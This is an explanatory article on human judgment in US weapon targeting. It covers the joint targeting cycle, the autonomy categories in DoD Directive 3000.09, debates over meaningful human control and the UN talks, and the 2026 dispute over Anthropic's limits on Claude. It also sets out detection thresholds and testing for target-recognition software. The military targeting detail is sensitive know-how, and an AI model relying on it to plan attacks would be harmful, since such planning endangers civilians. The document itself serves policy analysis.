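# Human Judgment in Weapon Targeting: Where People Decide and What They Delegate to Software

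## The targeting cycle and the kinds of weapon in it

Human judgment in weapon targeting is people's role in deciding what an armed force attacks, when, and with which weapon. Machines already do some of this work. Homing missiles steer themselves onto their targets, and databases store target lists. Software now also picks out possible targets from sensor feeds, ranks them and proposes a weapon for each, and some weapons can complete an attack without help. Armed forces that use such systems say that people still decide when to use force. That claim is hard to assess as it stands, because an attack results from many decisions, which different people make anywhere from years to seconds beforehand.

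The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, set out the country's targeting procedure in the manual *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon revised the manual in September 2024 and again in April 2026. As of June 2026 it had published neither revision, so the 2018 edition was the latest available to the public.

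Timing separates two kinds of targeting. In deliberate targeting, staff find, check and approve a target in advance, over hours to years. In dynamic targeting, a target appears, or staff confirm it, while operations are under way, and the people involved may have minutes or less. A single target can pass through both. Suppose an American-led force wants to destroy a truck that carries and launches ballistic missiles, and the truck is in a shelter at the edge of a town.

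### The six phases

The cycle starts with the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services' forces in an operation. Following guidance from the President and the Secretary of Defense, the commander sets aims and priorities, defines what counts as identifying a target, and names anyone who may validate targets on the commander's behalf. In the launcher example, the commander must decide whether enemy missiles matter enough to hunt. If they do, the commander can declare mobile launchers to be time-sensitive targets, meaning targets so dangerous or so fleeting that the force will pull aircraft and sensors off other work to attack them. Only the joint force commander may make that declaration, and doing so means accepting a higher risk, which can include a higher risk to civilians. One of the most important decisions affecting bystanders may therefore be made long before anyone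 has seen the launcher.

In the second phase, target development, analysts study the enemy's missile force as a system of launchers, resupply vehicles, command links, weather radars, fuel stores and roads. They judge how much each part contributes and how easily an attack could disrupt it. A launcher matters a great deal to the system, but it moves, so any report of its position is soon out of date. The analysts open an electronic folder on the launcher, and two checks may follow.

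Vetting is an optional check that the intelligence about a proposed target is accurate. The commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet a target when analysts may have misidentified it or civilians may also use it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because it would overstretch the agencies, and an agency's doubts do not bind the commander. Validation is a check that an attack would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims. A board normally does this and places approved targets on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if the attack must meet conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites belong on a separate no-strike list.

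People make at least two decisions in this phase. An analyst concludes that the shelter holds a launcher, and the board decides that the force may attack it. But the board works largely from the folder, so if the analyst has the facts wrong, the board can approve the wrong building even after a careful legal check.

Capabilities analysis, the third phase, is the most mathematical. Weaponeers, the specialists in weapon effects, work out how many weapons of which type the task needs, using models that account for the size, shape and hardness of the target and the height and angle of the attack. Trained staff also produce a collateral damage estimate, a structured forecast of the harm the attack would do to civilians and civilian objects. The commander makes the choice with the help of these figures. Where civilians may die, the Joint Chiefs write, the decision to strike "will not be determined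 solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", and cases that exceed the limits set for the region go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Each estimate also applies only to a specific weapon, place and time, such as two guided bombs on the shelter at three in the morning.

In the fourth phase, the commander approves, rejects or amends a draft list of targets ranked by priority. The draft may contain more targets than the force can attack, so staff draw a cut line through it. Intelligence agencies can object that destroying a target would deprive them of a source of information. Planners assign aircraft and weapons and send out orders. The commander's approval in this phase covers the whole list, on which the launcher is one entry.

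In the fifth phase, units plan and carry out their missions. Before attacking, they check that striking the target still serves the aim and that the location in its folder is correct. If the launcher is still in its shelter, the crew confirms what others decided earlier and releases its bombs. In the sixth phase, called combat assessment, staff establish what the weapons hit, how well they worked and what harm they did to civilians, and recommend whether to attack again. Their findings inform the next round of the cycle.

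### When the launcher drives away

Suppose instead that the truck leaves its shelter an hour before the strike. The staff already know a lot about it, but its location, its surroundings and the time available have all changed. They remain in the fifth phase but switch to a faster sequence of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

| Step | What happens to the launcher | What a person decides |
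|---|---|---|
| Find | A drone's sensor detects a large vehicle leaving the compound | An analyst decides whether the detection needs action now, can wait for deliberate targeting, or is no target at all |
| Fix | Operators point more sensors at the vehicle and pin down its position | An analyst declares a positive identification and estimates how long the launcher will stay within reach |
| Track | Sensors follow the vehicle along the coast road | An officer decides which sensors stay on it and which other task loses them |
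| Target | Staff check the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate collateral damage afresh and draw up options | The officer who holds the authority approves or refuses the attack |
| Engage | The order goes to an aircraft, whose crew releases a weapon | The crew confirms what it is looking at, and crew or controllers call off the attack if the scene changes |
| Assess | Sensors examine the result | An analyst judges whether the weapon hit, and an officer decides whether to fire again |

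If the sensors lose the truck behind a hill, the staff have to go back to the fix step, and perhaps to the find step. The rules of engagement in the fourth row are orders that state when, against whom and with whose permission force may be used.

The process is sometimes simpler than the table suggests. Staff can take several steps at once, and a single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can perform nearly the whole sequence, with much less coordination and a shorter approval. The people in the right-hand column may then be just one crew and the officer they talk to by radio. The Joint Chiefs keep the same general standard of evidence for dynamic targets as for other targets, but accept that staff may know less detail about a dynamic target before it is attacked.

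To attack a fleeting target quickly without skipping the checks, the Joint Chiefs recommend coordinating and deciding as much as possible in advance, and giving authority over the attack to the command post that has the best information. On this view, a fast attack can involve plenty of human judgment, most of it exercised earlier. But only some decisions can be made in advance. A commander can decide months ahead that a launcher is worth diverting an aircraft to attack, but can't know then whether a bus will be standing beside it. The collateral damage estimate for the shelter is also of little use on the coast road, because small changes in an attack can make a forecast of its effects wrong.

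### What the law requires of the people who decide

Through these decisions the force has to meet three duties under the law of war, the body of international law that governs the conduct of hostilities. Distinction is the duty to attack only military objectives and never to aim at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A missile launcher qualifies by its nature, so the hard part is to be sure that the truck is one. A school qualifies only while its use or position gives it a military role, for instance when troops fire from it, and it may regain its protection when they leave. Facts of that sort expire, and a target list can outlive them. (The United States also reads the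 definition widely enough to take in objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, a phrase that the treaty definition does not contain.)

Even an attack on a proper military objective must be proportionate, meaning that the harm the attacker expects to cause to civilians and their property must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Civilians whom the enemy uses as shields still count, unless they take a direct part in the fighting. The collateral damage estimate covers the expected harm, but no formula calculates the military advantage or converts lives into it. Judging proportionality is therefore harder to automate fully than identifying a truck.

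Precautions in attack are practical steps that reduce harm to civilians, such as gathering good intelligence on the target, using a smaller weapon, attacking at a different hour, or giving a warning where surprise is not essential. With the launcher, the officer might wait until it has passed the last houses. The duty continues after the attack is approved. If it becomes apparent before the attack is complete that the target is not lawful, the force must cancel or suspend the attack. A person or a system must therefore be able to notice the problem and stop the attack.

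### Semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by how much of the targeting cycle they carry out after a person activates them. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that gives its operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable.

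Selection separates the first category from the other two. The Department defines it as identifying a particular target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon may do almost everything else by itself, including detecting and tracking possible targets, bringing them to the operator's attention, putting the chosen ones in order, timing the shot and steering itself to the target. "Fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous, including those that lock on to a target only after launch. With these missiles, operators rely on tactics and procedure to make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when the seeker activates.

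A specific target group is a discrete set of targets, such as one particular formation of tanks. A type of tank is too broad. If an operator sends a missile at the launcher on the coast road, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends a drone to search twenty square kilometres and attack any launcher of that model, nobody has selected a target in the Department's sense, and the drone is acting as an autonomous weapon. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, describes a case between these two. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one. As the search goes on, the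 link weakens between the tank under attack and the group that a person chose.

A second vocabulary places the person in relation to a "loop" of decisions. In the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, semi-autonomous weapons have a human "in the loop", operator-supervised weapons have a human "on the loop" who can watch and halt them, and fully autonomous weapons leave the human "out of the loop". These terms match the directive's categories only roughly. They suggest three separate levels, but the directive treats an operator-supervised weapon as an autonomous weapon that a person can stop. "In the loop" can also suggest more involvement than there is, since someone who fires a homing missile chooses the target but may then have no further part in the attack.

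These labels don't depend on how advanced a weapon is. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself from the early 1990s, and Just Security regards it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A new missile with image-recognition software is semi-autonomous as long as an operator picks its target.

A weapon's category also depends on how it is designed and used, not only on what it can do. The American company Anduril makes two drones, the Altius 600 and 700, that can recognise and track targets and, according to a Just Security article, carry out an entire mission on their own. Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview cited in the same article, the company's chief executive said that once the drone has identified a possible target, the operator must still make the final call to engage or abort. If forces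 use the drones this way, they serve as semi-autonomous weapons despite having the abilities of autonomous ones, because their design and operating procedure require an operator's decision before they attack.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is "intended" to do, and a drone like the Altius arguably meets both definitions. In practice, the classification depends on what the drone is permitted to do, and permission is easier to change than an airframe. The Department forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon outside the bounds of its approval, so an officer should not be able to change the permission simply for convenience. Still, an observer cannot tell from a drone's appearance or specifications whether a person has to approve its attacks.

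These definitions date from January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued that June, gave the Secretary of War (the newer title of the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews, so the categories may change. Separately from these categories, the directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

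### Software that advises and weapons that strike

Targeting software gives people information, such as a detection, a ranking or a suggested pairing of a weapon with a target, whereas a weapon applies force. The Joint Chiefs classify targeting automation as "decision support technology", and Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems. On that reading, the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for managing targets, falls into none of the three categories, regardless of how much of the targeting cycle runs through it.

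Human judgment can be lost through either the weapon or the software. With a weapon, this happens at the end of the targeting cycle. A drone searching for launchers mistakes a mobile crane for one and attacks it, though no person chose the crane. With software, it can happen earlier, even when people follow the formal procedure. Suppose a program labels the crane as a launcher in the find step, and an officer with thirty seconds and no other source of information approves the attack. The missile is a semi-autonomous weapon with a human in the loop, and it hits what the officer selected, but the officer has only approved the program's mistake.

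The Pentagon partly acknowledges this danger. Bloomberg reports that in the April 2026 revision of the targeting manual, the Pentagon instructs the military to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war whatever automated tool they use. People now initiate actions, but the revision also anticipates systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor them. That would extend the idea of a human "on the loop" from single weapons to the whole targeting cycle. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

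In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or is the software that commands one. They reason that the Department's test already concerns function, and that software which assigns targets and decides when to strike performs that function even if each drone only carries out its commands. The argument is strong for software that directs weapons by itself, since a force could otherwise escape the rules by moving the decision from the drone to a server. But their definition still requires that no operator intervene, so it would exclude a program that recommends a target and waits for an officer to click, even if the officer has no way to tell a launcher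 from a crane.

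## How much human judgment the rules require

Governments have not agreed on how much human judgment the rules should require, or therefore on whether an officer's click on a recommended target shows enough of it. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many other states, as well as campaign groups, want meaningful human control, which would require a person to know certain things about an attack and be able to act on them in time. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the law of war, wants states to ban some autonomous weapons.

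### Why the American standard is flexible

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012, but its glossary doesn't define "appropriate". A 2018 US working paper, written for UN talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, describes it as a flexible term because no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon, every kind of warfare or even every function of a single weapon. A ship's crew can't aim by hand at a missile that will hit in ten seconds, so it uses its judgment in deciding whether to switch on an automatic gun. If a fishing boat drifts closer, the same crew has time to look before deciding what to do.

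In 2016 the US delegation had already distinguished control over a weapon from judgment over the use of force. It pointed out that operators might control every function of a weapon and still exercise little judgment if they press a button by reflex each time the system recommends a strike. A commander can exercise much more judgment by deciding where, when and why to release a weapon that then finds its own target. The American standard therefore need not require a person to approve each shot. By the same reasoning, the officer who approved the attack on the crane was at fault, but the directive offers no remedy in that case because the mistake began in the software.

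The directive's standard is flexible, but it comes with specific requirements. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match what its commander and operator intended, and if it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment, and most new autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. However, the directive sets no minimum time or information for a decision, and it does not reserve any kind of target for a human choice, even when the target is a person.

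The best argument for this approach is speed and accuracy. In 2018 the United States cited the Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot defence systems, whose automatic functions hit incoming missiles faster and more precisely than a human gunner could. The same argument applies to attack, since a missile that steers itself on to a moving truck is less likely to hit a house beside the road than a shell that nobody can correct after firing. A rule that required a person to control every function would forbid features that spare bystanders.

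That is a good argument for letting machines steer, but a weaker one for letting them choose targets. An interceptor needs little information about its surroundings beyond the speed and path of the incoming object, whereas a drone looking for trucks in a town needs a great deal. Another problem with the standard is that the department that wants a weapon also decides what level of judgment is appropriate for it, and an outsider has almost no way to show that the level was too low.

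### What meaningful human control adds

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, but it has no agreed definition. In a 2015 primer, the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed that operators should make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and should have enough information about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that the attack is lawful. They also proposed that the weapon be tested and the operator trained, which the Pentagon requires too. Their proposal differs from the Pentagon's rules mainly in requiring that operators have information about the attack itself.

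One reason for that demand is that the legal judgments about an attack depend on what is struck, when and where. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know these things precisely. Someone who sends a drone to hunt launchers for six hours is in effect approving attacks in surroundings that nobody has yet seen. The Red Cross therefore warns that the difficulty of predicting and limiting these weapons' effects makes it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians. A defender of the American standard can reply that the commander should reduce the area and the time until the surroundings are predictable, as the directive's limits on time and place imply. That answer works well for open sea or empty desert but is much less convincing for a coast road with buses on it.

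Responsibility is also in dispute. Before the November 2026 UN conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, warned that autonomous weapons could erode accountability for violations of the law. Suppose a drone attacks a school bus that the commander never chose, on a road that the programmer never knew existed. Pentagon officials answer that the operator and the chain of command remain responsible whatever the software does. This settles who must answer for the attack, but it doesn't give them the knowledge that would have prevented it, and a court may hesitate to convict someone of a war crime that they neither intended nor foresaw.

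Better machines would not answer the argument from dignity. It holds that only someone who understands what a life is may decide to end one, and a sensor that matches a shape to a profile has no such understanding. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". One reply is that artillery crews have long fired at map references someone else gave them and killed people they never saw, and that soldiers also kill from fear or revenge. If a machine would kill fewer bystanders, insisting on a human decision means more of them will die. Supporters of the dignity argument have to accept those deaths, at least in principle. Their argument is also much stronger against weapons that target people than against those that target radars, and the proposed bans reflect this.

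The Red Cross turns these concerns into rules that are easier to check than a requirement for "meaningful" control. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), it wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target humans, with restrictions on the rest. Since 2021 it has proposed that these restrictions limit targets to objects that are military by nature, cap the area, duration and scale of use, keep the weapons away from civilians, and ensure that a person can supervise them and switch them off in time. Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control.

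### Command in place of control

Another proposal is for people to decide earlier, because they will often be too slow to decide in the moment. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the Australian researcher Kate Devitt adapts the advance care directive from medicine, in which patients state while they are well what doctors may do once they can no longer decide. Before deploying an autonomous system, a commander would write an "advance control directive" recording which actions they authorise and in what circumstances. This is meant to ensure that people think carefully while they have time and that a named person answers for the result.

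Devitt's scheme is attractive because it matches how command already works. Officers give orders, set limits and take responsibility without controlling every shot a soldier fires. The scheme would also leave a document that an investigator could later compare with what the weapon did.

The comparison has two limits. Soldiers can notice that an order no longer fits the situation and hold their fire, but a weapon can do so only if its designers foresaw the problem and gave it a way to detect it. Patients who write an advance directive also bear the consequences of their own bad guesses, whereas in war those consequences fall on people who had no say in the document. Advance command therefore suits features of an attack that stay stable, such as the type of target and the edges of the search area, but it doesn't settle who will look for things that can change, such as the bus.

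Applied to particular cases, the standards come apart in different places:

| Case | US directive | Meaningful human control | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missile homes in on a launcher that an officer chose | Allowed | Allowed if the officer knew enough about the target and its surroundings | Outside the proposal, because a person selected the target |
| A drone searches twenty square kilometres for any launcher of one model | Possible after senior review | Doubtful unless the commander can predict the surroundings | Possible within limits on place, time and the presence of civilians |
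| A drone searches for enemy soldiers | Possible after senior review | Most supporters would refuse | Banned |
| An officer has thirty seconds to approve a target that software proposed | Allowed, because an operator selects the target | Refused if the officer cannot check the proposal | Outside the proposal, which concerns autonomous weapons |

Only a strict reading of "meaningful human control" covers the last case, in which a person takes part but adds nothing to the decision. Diplomats have spent most of their effort on weapons that act without a person, and the rules they have written or proposed address this case much less.

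### The UN talks and the British position

The UN group of governmental experts discussed drafts in 2024 and 2025 that combined the two terms, calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A News reports that by autumn 2026 the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Human Rights Watch and its partners wanted the treaty's review conference in November to order negotiations on a binding protocol within one year, before the weapons became entrenched in military practice.

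The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, most countries supported a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. The article also reports that the word "develop" replaced "negotiate" after some delegations objected. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

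Those 163 votes reflect the position of most governments, but the convention's members decide by consensus, so a few military powers can delay an agreement. For now, the decision does not change what a commander may do. The existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others, and none of its treaties sets a specific level of human control.

The United Kingdom's position is close to the American one in substance. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People could provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand, so Britain, like the United States, does not require a person to approve each shot. British governments have gone further than American ones in saying that their country has no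 fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. But in 2024 the government declined to follow a House of Lords committee's recommendation to adopt an official definition of such weapons, and without one it is hard to say which weapons Britain has ruled out.

### What changed in the United States in 2026

In the April 2026 revision of the targeting manual, which adds a chapter on the future of targeting, the Pentagon foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor them. According to a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished, the Pentagon writes that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the manual does not provide them.

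The Pentagon's reply to Bloomberg, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, does not contradict any of this, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter concerns what may come. The official also did not say which decisions count as critical. At present, a person has to approve an attack before it happens. If software initiated the attack while a person watched, that person would have to object in time to stop it. An attack would then proceed if the person was distracted or unsure, whereas now it would not.

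In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, another official went further and claimed that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive's 2023 text does not require a human in the loop, and it sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons. Even if no American force has yet used a weapon without an operator's decision, the department could change that practice without breaking its own rule.

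On 5 June President Donald Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The new version must ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and that its AI systems respect the chain of command. The White House also requires systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system would meet that definition if a person could monitor it and intervene. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", so the Pentagon can keep the present standard or rewrite it. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change".

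The deadline fell on 3 September. No new directive had been made public by early December, so the January 2023 version remains the latest available. The Pentagon could have issued a replacement without releasing it, as it did with the targeting manual. Meanwhile, it is building the organisation that would use such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to have a single headquarters for drone warfare operating by October 2027. The milestones Vincent lists cover career fields, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, but not the standard of human judgment.

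Congress may put the standard into law. NOTUS reports that the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. The planning clause matters most here because it would extend the American standard from weapons to the software that helps choose targets. But the senators borrowed the phrase without defining it, so an officer's thirty-second approval might still meet the standard.

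Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, fears that taking people out of the decision would make killing, and therefore war, easier. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warns that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months. A law that named the decisions reserved for people, without covering the technology itself, would partly address both concerns. Congress had not settled the final bill by early October, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

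### A supplier tries to set the limit by contract

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to impose a stricter limit than the government's own. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's court petition, which says the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September the Pentagon insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

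Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's limit on weapons mainly on grounds of reliability in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that today's leading AI systems are not dependable enough to select and engage targets with no human in the loop, and that the safeguards for using them that way do not exist. This claim is narrower than the dignity argument. Amodei allows that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence, so the objection would lapse if the systems became good enough.

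The limit was also narrow in that it left Claude available for intelligence analysis and operational planning. NOTUS repeats reports that the model helped organise a thousand attacks in the first day of the American campaign against Iran. Like Directive 3000.09, the contract would have restricted weapons that act alone, but it would not have stopped a hurried officer from approving whatever Claude proposed.

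The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the barred purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so the dispute was mostly about who sets the limits on its use. When talks failed, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence work on security grounds. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

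Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that Anthropic had put its restrictions into the model as well as the contract. This gives the government its best argument, because a model trained to refuse can stop working in the middle of an operation, whereas a supplier enforces a contract term by suing after the buyer breaks it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, found it reasonable to worry that a "critical defense system" that relied on Claude might "fail to engage".

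Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. The Pentagon could also have bought from another supplier, as Amodei accepted it was entitled to do. A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under a different law. Lin called the government's record "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and she found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

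In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). A victory would lift the designation but would not give Anthropic its limit back. Under NSPM-11, national security agencies must now ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. Where the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against that policy, unless a temporary waiver applies.

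## Decisions made before a weapon is fielded

The dispute over Claude was about who may set a system's limits before troops use it. Courts never review most such limits. When an officer has thirty seconds to approve an attack on a truck, engineers have already chosen what the software looks for and the confidence level required for it to report a detection. Testers have chosen the conditions for its trials, and lawyers have judged whether the armed forces may use the weapon. Some weapons also need approval from senior officials. All these people exercise judgment on the officer's behalf without knowing the specific target the officer will face.

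### What the software may call a target

Recognition software learns from labelled examples, so its designers begin by choosing the labels. They have to decide, for example, whether "missile launcher" includes a decoy, a burnt-out launcher or a resupply truck on the same chassis. They also have to collect pictures of harmless things that look similar. If they include no pictures of mobile cranes, the software may give a crane the nearest label it has, and the officer who sees that label can't tell that cranes were missing from the examples.

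A label also covers only part of what the law requires. Software can learn to recognize a soldier with a rifle, but the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and few training images are likely to show them. Designers who restrict a weapon's targets to launchers or radars avoid most of this difficulty. Before a weapon subject to senior review enters development, Department of Defense officials must verify that its "target selection and engagement logic" and the plan for using it together account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

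### The detection threshold

Recognition software typically gives each object a score, and its designers set the score above which the software flags an object as a launcher. In setting this threshold, they also decide how many false alarms and missed launchers the force will accept.

Suppose the software examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. At a loose setting, it detects 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. It therefore flags 90 launchers and 198 other objects, so 31% of its flags are right. At a stricter setting, it detects 70% of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.2% of everything else. It therefore flags 70 launchers and about 20 other objects, so 78% of its flags are right, but it misses 30 launchers.

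Moving from the strict setting to the loose one finds 20 more launchers and adds about 178 false flags, roughly nine for each extra launcher. Which setting is better depends on what happens after an object is flagged. If analysts check every flag against other sources and need five minutes for each, the loose setting gives them 24 hours of work and the strict one seven and a half. A force desperate to find launchers might gladly accept the extra work. If a drone attacks everything it flags, it will attack 198 wrong objects on the loose setting and about 20 on the strict one. But the strict setting also puts people at risk, because it misses 20 more launchers, each of which can fire at a city.

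Engineers can measure these trade-offs, but they have no special authority to decide how many wrong attacks are acceptable for each launcher destroyed. A developer who tunes the software for the best test score makes that decision anyway, perhaps without noticing. Senior officials who answer for the consequences should make it instead. Advised by testers and lawyers, they should set the highest error rates they will accept for each use and each kind of surroundings, and the commander can then choose within those limits for a particular mission. A commander under missile fire has the strongest reason to loosen the setting, so the decision should not be left entirely to the commander, even though the commander knows the area best.

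The directive makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", not avoiding all risk by never attacking. It gives no figure for an acceptable level and doesn't specify who must find it acceptable.

Any figure would also hold only for certain surroundings. If *p* is the share of objects that are launchers, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When launchers become rarer, *p* falls and so does the result, even if the software performs exactly as before:

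| Launchers among 10,000 objects | Setting | Launchers flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flags that are right | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Loose | 90 | 198 | 31% | 10 |
| 100 | Strict | 70 | about 20 | 78% | 30 |
| 10 | Loose | 9 | about 200 | 4% | 1 |
| 10 | Strict | 7 | about 20 | 26% | 3 |

The error rates can also change. Near a port full of mobile cranes, the strict setting's false-alarm rate might rise from 0.2% to 1%. With 100 launchers among the 10,000 objects, the software would then flag 99 wrong objects, and 41% of its flags would be right instead of 78%. An officer who learned to trust the software in the desert would see no sign of this change on the screen.

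### What the tests can establish

These rates come from testing. Verification checks that engineers built a system to its specification, and validation checks that the resulting system does its job. The Department of Defense requires both for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, followed by realistic trials against an enemy who adapts. Testers should try the launcher software on trucks under netting, on decoys and under jamming, and they must keep testing whether an intruder could tamper with it. In a June letter about the directive, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) raised the possibility that an adversary might manipulate a weapon to make it hit friendly troops or civilians, and he asked how the department balances rapid adoption against that danger.

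Measuring a rare error rate takes many tests. To be about 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.2%, testers must show the software about 1,500 objects that aren't launchers and see no false alarms. If one occurs, they need more objects. The objects must also vary as real ones do, because testers can learn little about the false-alarm rate at a port from 1,500 pictures of the same three lorries. Testers also can't establish the rate on a wet coast road from objects filmed in Nevada, however many they use, unless they have reason to think the difference doesn't matter.

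Weapons also change after the trials. The directive requires testers to confirm that the military can quickly reprogram an AI system on new data, which is sensible because an enemy will change how its vehicles look. Earlier tests don't cover the new version, so the department requires further testing after a change to ensure that the system "has retained its safety features", in the words of the Congressional Research Service. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the surroundings that call for new tests. The crane-filled port should count as such a change if someone notices it.

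AI now writes some of the code in military systems, which gives testers another source of faults to look for. Under Pentagon rules in force since 8 September, developers must treat such code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that development teams remain accountable for the code and must record which AI models they used, which gives investigators a starting point if a reviewer misses a subtle bug.

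### What the operator sees and can stop

Designers also decide how much of this uncertainty the officer sees. One screen might show a red box around the truck, the word "launcher" and a button marked "approve". Another might show the picture, the fact that it is forty minutes old, a middling score and "crane" as the next most likely label. The same software could drive both screens. The second takes a few seconds longer to use, but it gives the officer something to judge. The choice of screen can affect who dies, since people tend to accept a machine's output.

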